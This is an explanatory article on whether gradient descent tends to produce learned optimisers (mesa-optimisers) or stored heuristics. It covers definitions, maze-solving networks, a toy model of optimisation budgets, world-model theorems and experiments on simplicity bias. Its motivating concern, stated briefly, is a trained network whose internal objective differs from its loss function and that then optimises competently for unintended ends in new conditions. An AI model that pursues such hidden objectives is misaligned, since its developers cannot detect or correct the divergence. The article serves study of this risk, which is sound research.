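# Does gradient descent favour optimisers over heuristics? The arguments, the universal approximation theorems and the evidence

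## Optimisers, heuristics and what training selects

A trained neural network can do well on a task by storing many specific responses, each suited to some kind of input, or by running a general procedure that searches through possible answers to each new input and returns a good one. AI safety researchers call the stored responses heuristics, and they call a system that runs such a search an optimiser. Since 2019 they have debated which of the two the usual training methods tend to produce. The debate draws on approximation theory, on experiments with small networks, on game-playing programs and on attempts to read the internal workings of trained networks.

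### Networks and training

A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple operation. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, which pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a non-linear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the answer. The programmer chooses the arrangement of units, called the architecture, and the weights then determine which function the network computes.

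Training sets the weights. A loss function expresses in a single number how badly the network's outputs do on the training data, so lower is better. Gradient descent starts from random weights, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

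where $\theta$ is the full list of weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training repeats this step many times, usually estimating the slopes from a small random batch of data. Because each step leads only to a nearby network, the process can settle on one that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

The loss also depends only on outputs. *Inner Alignment*, a plain-language introduction to this area, describes a network trained to recognise cats from pictures in which every cat is white. A network that labels anything white with four legs a cat may score as well as one that recognises cats, and a programmer who looks only at the scores will notice nothing wrong.

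Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, giving some more weight than others, and a small network then transforms what each position has gathered. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. It goes through the same number of layers however hard the input is, which limits how many computing steps can run in sequence. The model writes text by running a forward pass for each new token and adding that token to its input, so the text it has already written can serve as working memory.

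### What counts as an optimiser

Much of the later debate starts from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A heuristic maps a situation to a response without comparing alternatives at the time of use.

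Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by considering possible tools until one held water well. Hubinger and colleagues say that most image classifiers, like the cap, are products of optimisation but do not optimise anything themselves.

Gradient descent meets the definition, since it searches through possible weights for ones with low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below". A plainer name is "learned optimiser". The term describes a whole network that runs a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent within its weights.

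Hubinger and colleagues took up the question because of a safety concern. Training scores a network's outputs without checking what objective a learned optimiser represents, so a network could score well even if its objective differs from the one in the loss function. In new conditions, it might then competently optimise for something its programmers did not intend.

On some tasks, a learned optimiser can't outperform fixed rules. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, where a short list of rules (complete a row of three if you can, block your opponent's row if you must, and so on) is enough for perfect play. A program could also play perfectly by working through every possible continuation before each move. Someone who saw only the two programs' games might be unable to tell which was which.

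In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger defended defining optimisers by mechanism. The host, Daniel Filan, raised the objection that gradient descent selects on behaviour, so a behavioural definition ought to be easier to reason about. Hubinger replied that a network that searches and a network full of heuristics can behave identically on the training data and then differ on new inputs. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. These biases act on internal features such as simplicity, so we need to know what an optimiser looks like inside before asking whether training favours it.

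The definition, however, is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that nobody had a general, precise definition of "optimiser", and that this and the difficulty of interpreting networks would make it hard to judge whether a given system was one. Hubinger guessed on the AXRP podcast that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was largely a collection of heuristics, although from the outside it looked as if it was trying to win.

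A rival definition, in Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), avoids the difficulty by leaving out internal search. Under this definition, an optimising system tends to evolve towards a predictable target configuration, and a robust one does so from a wide range of starting points. This is a reasonable account of optimisation in the physical world, but it is less useful here because the dispute is about whether training favours search or rules. Almost any robot that navigates competently towards an exit would qualify, whichever it used.

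### A network that solves mazes

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. At least three kinds of solution are possible.

If training always uses the same maze, the network need only store a list of turns in its weights, and that list is useless in any other maze.

It can also apply a rule such as following a wall, which means taking the leftmost open passage at every junction and turning round at dead ends. This rule needs no map and will lead it from an entrance on the outer edge to an exit on the outer edge, though with a detour into each dead end it meets. If the target lies in the middle of the maze, behind walls that do not connect to the outside, the rule can lead it round in circles for ever.

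The network can instead use breadth-first search, which marks every cell one step from the start, then every unmarked cell one step from those, and so on until it reaches the finish. Tracing the marks backwards gives a shortest route. The candidates are partial routes, the objective is to reach the finish in as few steps as possible, and the procedure also works in mazes the network was not trained on.

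In a maze where the leftmost corridor leads straight to the exit, all three networks return the same path and have the same loss.

The wall rule and search are more alike than these descriptions suggest. *Inner Alignment* explains depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, as the rule of always going along one wall. In a maze without loops, the two can visit the corridors in the same order. But a depth-first search keeps track of the branches it has tried, discards the failures and returns the route that survives, while the wall-follower's output includes every detour.

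One real network, DT-Net, is close to this boundary. It is recurrent, meaning that it applies the same block of layers repeatedly. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) studied a DT-Net trained only on small mazes (9 × 9 pixels) that had no loops and started at a dead end. With 3,000 repetitions of the block, it solved every test maze of this kind up to 99 × 99. The paper also compared its outputs with those of dead-end filling, an algorithm that repeatedly blocks off any cell with a single open neighbour, except the start and finish, until only the route is left. The two agreed on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. When a maze had loops, both failed in the same way, by leaving the loops in the answer.

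The match was not complete. DT-Net's accuracy on small mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start could have several open neighbours, although dead-end filling still works in such mazes. Even a perfect match would have been open to interpretation. Dead-end filling adapts to each new maze, as a search does, but it does this by repeating one local rule. It never compares two routes or represents a goal such as shortness. Under the 2019 definition it is probably a heuristic, but a borderline one.

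### Two ways to grade the difference

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) responded to the definition by splitting optimisation into two clusters. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets a score for it and tries again, and only its final choice counts. A typical example is simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a candidate solution and gradually becomes less likely to accept changes for the worse. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies one path, using its sensors to adjust its course, and every adjustment affects what it can do next. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on Demski's distinction, imagines a device that can teleport to any point in space and back. Finding the missile's target by selection would take something like that device.

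Demski's examples range from inert systems to agent-like ones. A thermostat corrects the temperature with a simple feedback loop. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target written down inside it. A guided missile may model where its target is going, but it probably steers by formula. A chess program is a controller because each move counts in the real game, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many continuations first. Of these, only the chess program clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. Demski doubted that the definition drew the line in the right place, because a powerful controller might behave much like an agent without any internal search. A wall-following network is a weak controller of this kind, and a large enough collection of better rules could be a strong one.

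Where Demski looks at whether a system tries out options, Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, looks at when the work gets done. A direct optimiser works out its answer afresh for each case. Faced with a maze $m$, it looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_r U(r, m),$$

where $U$ scores a route $r$ in that maze. Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves and estimates how good each branch is, works like this. An amortised optimiser does its work in advance. From examples of mazes $m_i$ with good routes $r_i$, training looks for weights

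$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\phi(m_i), r_i\big),$$

where $f_\phi$ is the network and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. A new maze then gets the answer $f_{\phi^*}(m)$ at the price of a forward pass. The expense of training is spread over all later uses, hence "amortised".

More computing time lets a direct optimiser search deeper, while an amortised optimiser is limited by how well its learned mapping works on new cases. Many systems combine the two. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used learned networks to suggest moves and judge positions in a tree search. Millidge notes that people do something similar, acting from habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 summary of the post, therefore treats direct and amortised optimisation as two ends of a spectrum.

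Ordinary training on examples is amortised by construction. In Millidge's terms, a learned optimiser is a direct optimiser that arises inside an amortised one. This can happen because, for some problems, the best way to map inputs to answers is to solve each input from scratch. Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and no loops. Across many passes, a model can write intermediate results in its outputs and use them in later passes.

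The same model can look like a poor set of heuristics when it has to answer at once and like an optimiser when it can write first. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave language models 100 pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path, or a report that there was none. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15, eight of which were empty or nearly empty grids with a straight route. With a medium allowance for reasoning, it solved 96. In the reasoning traces that Rodríguez Salgado examined, models typically copied the picture into a grid of text and then tried out paths step by step, in effect a breadth-first search written in prose. Any claim about whether a network is an optimiser therefore has to specify whether the network can write out its reasoning before answering.

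### Three separate claims

The case that training favours optimisers needs three things to be true:

1. Representation: some setting of the network's weights makes it run a search.
2. Advantage: on the task in question, a search procedure would score better than heuristics.
3. Discovery: gradient descent, starting from random weights, would arrive at such a setting.

A network may be able to represent an optimiser even when training does not favour one. For example, a big enough network could run a full search of tic-tac-toe, but the search would have no advantage over a list of rules, so training need not produce it.

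An optimiser can have an advantage over heuristics on a task even when the network cannot represent it. For example, breadth-first search would easily solve a maze whose route is forty cells long. A ten-layer network in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring cells cannot solve it with any choice of weights, because information can travel only ten cells and so cannot get from one end of the route to the other.

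Even if both hold, gradient descent may fail to find a search algorithm, a problem Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent needs a path of fairly steady improvement, and a search algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. If a maze-solving network marks cells outwards from the start but cannot yet trace the marks back, its routes are no better than before. A new rule of thumb, in contrast, can lower the loss a little as soon as it appears. A result from Knutson and colleagues might fit this picture. When they trained new networks on mazes that included some with loops, accuracy across their tests rose sharply, but the networks carried over less well to larger mazes, and no known algorithm clearly matched their outputs. This is weak evidence, since the networks could have been using an algorithm that nobody recognised.

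Gradient descent can find a search algorithm only if the network's weights can encode one. Search need not fit the training data better than rules do, however. If both fit equally well, a bias towards compact solutions could still lead training to favour search.

Different evidence bears on each claim. The universal approximation theorems concern how closely networks can match arbitrary functions, so they can support only the claim about representation. Evidence about discovery has to come from training experiments and from inspecting trained networks. Hubinger and colleagues' best-known argument, a simple model of training in varied environments, is mainly about advantage.

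## The argument from varied tasks

A rule of thumb helps only in the kinds of situation that training has covered, while a search can also work out answers in new ones. This difference should matter more as tasks become more varied. Hubinger and colleagues formalised this intuition in a small mathematical model, in which training has a limited amount of optimisation that can go towards tuning responses or building a search procedure. The model addresses only the claim that search has an advantage over heuristics. It assumes that a network can represent a search procedure and that gradient descent can find one.

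### A budget of bits

The budget is optimisation power, measured in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues start from the hypothesis that any given standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits. With fewer bits, some of the remaining policies will fall short of the standard.

Training can supply the bits by adjusting the weights until the network's responses suit the task, or the trained network can supply them when it runs by searching among its possible actions. In 2019, developers typically used far more computing power to train a model than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that this generally favoured tuned heuristics. Their exceptions were Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs relied on a hand-written tree search. They argued that a network trained to play chess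 well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn a similar one.

Suppose an environment has $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend, a number roughly proportional to the number of training steps. A search that contributes $x$ bits to each instance costs $f(x)$ bits of training to build. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning, and since tuning for one instance does nothing for the others, each instance gets only a share of them. The search is reusable, so every instance gets all $x$ of its bits. The total for each instance is

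$$T(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The model assumes that training finds the $x$ that maximises $T(x)$ while keeping $f(x)$ no greater than $P$. The shares are equal because the aim is to raise the worst performance on any instance, though Hubinger and colleagues note that the argument also works for average performance.

Where $f$ is smooth, the best $x$ is the point at which the slope of $T$ is zero:

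$$T'(x) = 1 - \frac{f'(x)}{N} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad f'(x) = N.$$

One more bit of search adds a bit to all $N$ instances and costs $f'(x)$ bits of training. Strengthening the search therefore pays until the next bit would cost $N$. (This gives a maximum as long as each extra bit costs more than the last.)

The condition finds the best strength for a search, but a network might do better with no search at all. In that case each instance gets $P/N$ bits. Search wins if

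$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x > \frac{P}{N}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad N > \frac{f(x)}{x}.$$

Search breaks even when the number of instances equals the average number of bits used in training to build each bit of search. Suppose $P = 10{,}000$ and a 30-bit search takes 5,000 bits to build. It then breaks even at 5,000/30, or about 167 instances.

| Instances ($N$) | Bits per instance, tuning only | Bits per instance, tuning and search |
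|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 + 30 = 80 |
| 167 | 60 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| 500 | 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 + 30 = 30.5 |

The two conditions can give different answers. Suppose that any search takes 2,000 bits to set up and that $f(x) = 2{,}000 + \tfrac{10}{3}x^2$, so a 30-bit search again takes 5,000 bits. With 200 instances, $f'(x) = N$ gives $x = 30$ and a total of 55 bits, compared with 50 for tuning alone. With 100 instances, it gives $x = 15$ and a total of 87.5 bits, so even the best available search does worse than tuning alone, which gives 100.

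$P$ does not appear in the break-even rule. Doubling it to 20,000 gives 200 bits per task without search and 180 with it at $N = 100$, and 40 without and 60 with it at $N = 500$, the same gaps as before. A longer training run therefore does not make search more favourable, except that $P$ must be at least $f(x)$. With only 4,000 bits, training could not build this search.

More training can, however, make the comparison irrelevant. Suppose a task, such as tic-tac-toe, needs only $B$ bits per instance for a perfect score. Tuning alone is then enough once $P/N$ reaches $B$. With 500 instances and $B = 40$, that takes 20,000 bits of training, whereas a network with the 30-bit search needs 10,000. Between those two budgets, only the searching network gets a perfect score. Above 20,000 bits both do, so the score no longer favours either.

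Hubinger and colleagues suggested, based on the role of $N$, that developers who want to avoid learned optimisers could keep each system's task narrow and build many specialised services instead of one general system.

### Testing the assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and some of them affect the result a great deal.

Real tasks rarely need a completely different policy for every instance. If 500 mazes fall into 50 groups, and one rule solves all the mazes in each group, training only has to tune 50 rules. $N$ is then effectively 50, well below break-even. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is vague, because an environment can be uniform in its broad features but random in its details, so the count depends on the level of detail considered. They suggest imagining that variety changes at one level while the others stay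 fixed. This makes the argument coherent but doesn't provide a way to measure $N$ for real training data.

The model also requires the instances to be similar enough for a single search procedure to work on all of them. Mazes fit this description fairly well because their routes differ but the rules of movement stay the same, whereas a mixture of mazes and tax returns doesn't fit because the two tasks share no such rules.

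This matters for the assumption that $f$ is independent of $N$. Hubinger and colleagues defend it on the ground that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, though they concede that the independence will not be complete. But a search has to have some way of telling which options exist, what each would lead to and how good the result would be, and this knowledge may differ from one instance to the next. Suppose it costs $k$ extra bits of training per instance, so that the full cost is $f_0 + kN$. The total for each instance becomes

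$$\frac{P - f_0}{N} + x - k,$$

and break-even moves to $N = f_0/(x - k)$. With $f_0 = 5{,}000$, $x = 30$ and $k = 10$, that is 250 instances instead of 167. If $k$ is 30 or more, search never pays, however varied the task.

Adding the bits from tuning to the bits from search assumes that the two rule out different options. If tuning has already steered the network away from some dead ends, a search that eliminates the same ones adds nothing. If the overlap is complete, an instance gets only the larger of the two numbers. Search is then better only if $x$ exceeds $P/N$, which in the worked example means more than 333 instances, so the break-even point does depend on $P$. Tuning and search can also reinforce each other, as they did in AlphaGo.

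The formula does not count the computation needed to run the search. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a network's limited computing power puts a ceiling on $x$, and for simple methods the ceiling is low. A search that just generates candidates and tests them must try about $2^x$ of them to gain $x$ bits. For the 30-bit search in the example, that is about a billion candidates per instance. Breadth-first search needs far fewer steps because it exploits the structure of mazes, but training then has to supply that structure. A time limit on each answer would further strengthen the case for heuristics.

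Finally, the model leaves out whether gradient descent can reach search. If the first 4,000 bits of a 5,000-bit search algorithm bring no improvement, gradient descent may put the whole budget into tuning, even where search would have performed better.

The model's qualitative conclusion is more robust than its numbers. If training can produce one search that serves all the instances and contributes more to each than adapting it requires, enough variety will make that search better than separately tuned responses. How much variety is enough depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real network.

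### The example of evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model with biology, where evolution is the base optimiser and the environment is highly diverse. They argue that the policies of plants, which evolution tuned directly, have to be very simple because evolution must spread its optimisation power over so many possible conditions. Animals with nervous systems can do some optimising of their own, using information from their immediate surroundings. Humans do the most, and can find good policies in environments unlike any that their ancestors met.

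They offer this as an evocative analogy that they don't expect to survive close scrutiny, and as "to some extent, an existence proof". It shows that a process of small, unplanned improvements once produced optimisers, which is relevant to whether gradient descent could. But one success is little evidence of how often to expect others. Most living things have no brain, and plants thrive in nearly every habitat on land, so a varied world does not by itself make simple policies fail.

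The comparison between plants and animals is also a loose test of the effect of variety. A rooted plant has fewer possible actions than an animal, so the two face different tasks even in the same environment. Evolution also selects DNA, which shapes the brain indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues think that having to encode the brain in DNA added a pressure towards compact designs that ordinary deep learning lacks.

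### Does search generalise so well?

The model rests on the idea that search copes well with variety in general. A well-known pair of theorems seems to rule this out. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, considers every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options. It proves that, on average over all these assignments, any two search methods that never test the same option twice do equally well after the same number of tests. A sophisticated method therefore does no better on average than picking options at random, and any gains it makes on some problems are offset by equal losses on others.

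However, the theorems only compare one search with another, so searching can still beat answering without a search. Suppose two options each score 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Always picking the same option scores 0.5 on average, while testing both and keeping the better one scores 0.75. The theorems also average over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern, whereas in a real maze neighbouring cells connect and walls stay where they are.

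The theorems do undermine the idea that one search algorithm can be efficient on every problem. To beat random testing, a search must contain assumptions that fit its problems, and learning those assumptions uses some of the training. This is another reason to doubt that $f$ stays fixed as tasks become more varied.

A different challenge comes from psychology, where Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in their 2009 article *Homo Heuristicus* that simple rules can predict better than methods that use more information and computation. One example is take-the-best, a rule that can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. It checks clues, such as whether a city has a top football team, in order of reliability and decides by the first one on which the cities differ. When there was little data to learn from, this rule often predicted new cases better than methods that weighed all the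 clues together. They also discussed investment, where none of 14 more elaborate strategies consistently did better on new data than dividing money equally among the available assets.

They explain this by splitting a prediction method's expected error into bias (from wrong built-in assumptions), variance (from reacting to accidents in the data it saw) and noise that no method can remove. A simple rule may have more bias but so much less variance that its total error is smaller.

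Search makes errors of this sort worse, because it selects the option that looks best. Suppose 1,000 options are equally good and a system estimates the value of each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The top-ranked option will look about 3.2 units better than average but be no better than the rest, so the system will have applied ten bits of optimisation power to noise. Optimisation power in the model measures how far a search narrows the options, on the assumption that it narrows them towards good ones.

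In chess or a fully visible maze, the rules determine exactly what each move does, so this objection is weak as long as the search can look far enough ahead. It is much stronger for an agent that has to estimate the effects of its actions from limited experience. So whether search helps on varied tasks depends on how well the system can predict those effects.

### What varied goals require an agent to encode

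Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model encoded in its behaviour. A world model, in their sense, gives the approximate probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far.

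Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent is rational or that it has any particular architecture. They assume only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If $p$ is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can question the agent about different goals can work out an estimate $\hat{p}$ with

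$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $\delta = 0.5$, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible policy. For a transition with $p = 0.5$, the error is then at most $\sqrt{0.5/5}$, or about 0.32, for goals up to depth 11, which is a weak constraint. For depth 101 it is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50}$, or 0.10. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if it keeps to that rate on long enough goals. Its probabilities for rare transitions can still be inaccurate. If $p = 0.01$, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself.

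The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Imagine a robot and a jammed door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot has to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

- light a red lamp first, and then have the door open at most $k$ times;
- light a green lamp first, and then have the door open more than $k$ times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of these outcomes, so its choice of lamp shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. When $k$ is 0, green is almost certain to succeed, but red becomes more likely to succeed as $k$ rises. The door opens at most six times with a probability of 35%, and at most seven times with a probability of 62%, so the best policy switches from green to red at $k = 7$. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7.

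A less capable robot may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely outcome only if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. It must therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt involves two sub-goals (get to the door and push, then see the required result) and the lamp adds one more. Repeating the procedure for every transition yields the whole world model. The agent needs to be competent only at these test goals, $n$ for each transition.

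The multi-step goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also considered agents whose goals concern only the next state. To be optimal, such an agent needs to encode only the best action for each goal, and it may be impossible to infer the probabilities of outcomes from its choices. If all actions have the same effects, for instance, every choice is optimal, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. No procedure can extract even a rough world model from such a policy. A task can therefore contain many different goals without requiring a world model, if each goal takes just one step.

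Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and queried them with goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate. These agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, though the extraction procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover an existing model, not whether an agent built without one would develop one.

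In this theorem, Richens and colleagues vary the goal within one fixed environment, while the $N$ instances of the toy model could be different environments, such as different mazes. They argue that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments, because it must then encode which features of the world cause which others.

### Extensions and replies in 2026

Several papers have since relaxed the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The paper also shows that choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover the model, which demands much less of the agent. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World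 Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) gives a related result for agents that see only part of the state and can repeatedly restart from similar conditions.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires competence only on average, rather than on every goal, which is closer to what training rewards. The bound on the average error then falls as the number of attempts grows, down to a floor proportional to the average failure rate. For agents with a partial view, Nayebi proved that memory must distinguish between histories that require clearly different predictions. All these conclusions depend on the tests, since the agent need not make a distinction that no goal depends on.

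In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) objected to the demand for uniform competence. They proved that, for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal policy without memory exceeds that rate on some deep enough goal. The proof does not cover agents with memory, which the 2025 theorem allows. Their practical point is still reasonable, since a web agent may handle login pages reliably and do very badly elsewhere. Lu and colleagues therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time. If an agent is competent at goals that isolate a particular transition, its policy must encode that transition's probability accurately, even if it is wrong about the rest of the world. However, their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent only on transitions whose probabilities are already known.

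### A world model is not yet a search

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes a policy, which predicts the action to take, from a model of the world's dynamics, which predicts what an action will lead to. The theorems show that the information in such a model can be recovered from the policy. But a learned optimiser must also use this information to compare options. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, an essay on the origins of goal-driven behaviour, treats three things as separate requirements: a goal, a world model, and a mechanism that runs the model repeatedly to look for good actions. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

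An agent could pass all the test goals without searching. An environment the size of the one in the experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With ten attempts per test, each transition needs ten either-or goals, so a table of 20,000 stored first moves covers every test goal. A second table, with 400 entries, can hold the best step from each of the 20 states towards each of the 20 possible destinations. An agent that only looked up entries in these tables would succeed as often as any agent could. Its first moves would reveal the world model, because whoever filled in the table had to know or learn the probabilities, but the agent would never compare two options.

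Cifuentes gives a starker example. After the first move, an agent can meet the test goals with the best possible probability by acting at random, because with no time limit it will eventually return to the right state and try the right action. Only the first move requires skill, and the agent can use a stored answer for that.

Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no network could store a table with a separate answer for each one. It would need something more compact, which might be a search over its world model or a set of rules that each cover a large family of goals. The theorems don't show which, because they place no limit on how much the agent can store or how long it can compute.

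## The argument from compression and the objection from computing cost

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument is that training may favour search even where search scores no better than rules, because search can be a shorter solution. Some tasks need a complicated policy, yet training tends to favour simple solutions. A search procedure can describe a complicated policy briefly, because the weights only have to encode how to find good responses, not the responses themselves.

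They expect this effect to be strongest on tasks whose details vary widely while the overall structure stays the same. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, a tree search guided by rules of thumb, works in all of them. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise gains nothing from compression, because its data have no structure to exploit.

### One long maze

In the model of varied tasks, search has an advantage only when there are many instances, but compression can favour search even when there is only one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that trains on a single maze, so long and complicated that a list of its turns would take up a lot of space. A general maze-solving algorithm might be shorter than that list, so training could produce a network that solves all mazes even though it trained on only one.

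Suppose the route passes 2,000 junctions, each with two ways forward. Storing it takes 2,000 bits. If a breadth-first search takes 200 characters of code, at eight bits each, it needs only 1,600. The code doesn't have to describe the maze, because the network receives the maze as its input. In a maze with 100 junctions, the stored route needs only 100 bits, far fewer than the search. But storing the routes for twenty such mazes would take 2,000 bits again, while the same search code would work for all of them. Search therefore gains an advantage in length of code as routes get longer or the mazes more numerous.

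But a heuristic can be shorter than search. In a maze where following a wall leads to the exit, and where training accepts any path that gets there, wall-following is a shorter solution than breadth-first search because it keeps no record of visited cells. A preference for short solutions would then favour the heuristic. The argument from compression favours search over a long list of responses only where no short rule works.

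### Kolmogorov complexity

The usual formal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of bits $x$ and a fixed programming language $U$, it is

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that prints $x$ and stops. A million zeros have low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, since a short program can generate either. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million. There are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits, so short programs run out quickly, and fewer than one string in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

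Changing the programming language shifts $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can calculate $K$ for every string, so researchers estimate it with compression algorithms.

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. A very short program can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. With 20 items, this takes about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ shuffles on average, or 77 years at a billion shuffles a second. The code for exhaustive search is also short because so much of the work is left until the program runs.

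### Why gradient descent might prefer short solutions

Gradient descent reduces the loss without measuring program length, so the argument needs another link between training and compactness. Hubinger and colleagues suggest several. Developers may penalise the weights or make parts of the network share them. A network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently. Training may also favour simple functions even without these constraints.

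In 2022, defenders of the argument proposed a more specific mechanism. If a solution depends on only a few of the weights, the rest can vary without breaking it. A compact solution therefore fills more of weight space, and training is more likely to reach it. If we treat the weights as a string of bits, a solution that fixes $k$ of them and leaves the others free takes up roughly a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all possible settings. If the 1,600-bit search and the 2,000-bit route fixed exactly that many bits of the weights, the search would fill $2^{400}$ times as much space as the route.

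This argument works only if simple functions fill more of weight space and training tends to end up in the larger regions. Experiments support both conditions, at least for one kind of simplicity.

### Experiments on simplicity bias

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested the first claim without training a network. They used a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function is a table of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, such tables. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

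A few functions turned up again and again, whereas hardly any would have appeared twice if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function accounts for about 1% of all settings and probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion samples are too few to measure a probability of $10^{-30}$. All the common functions were simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure based on how many distinct patterns a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the table.

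The second claim requires a comparison with trained networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made one in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of gradient descent, which uses random batches of data. They trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then recorded its answers on 100 new images. They repeated this from a million different random starts. They also estimated how often each set of answers would come from random weights that fitted the training data. They used an approximation based on infinitely wide networks, because finding such weights by chance would take far too long.

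There are about $10^{30}$ possible ways to label the 100 images. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both gradient descent and random draws from all the weights that fit the data. The two probabilities for a given labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. On this task, gradient descent behaved much like a random draw, as the argument about volume requires.

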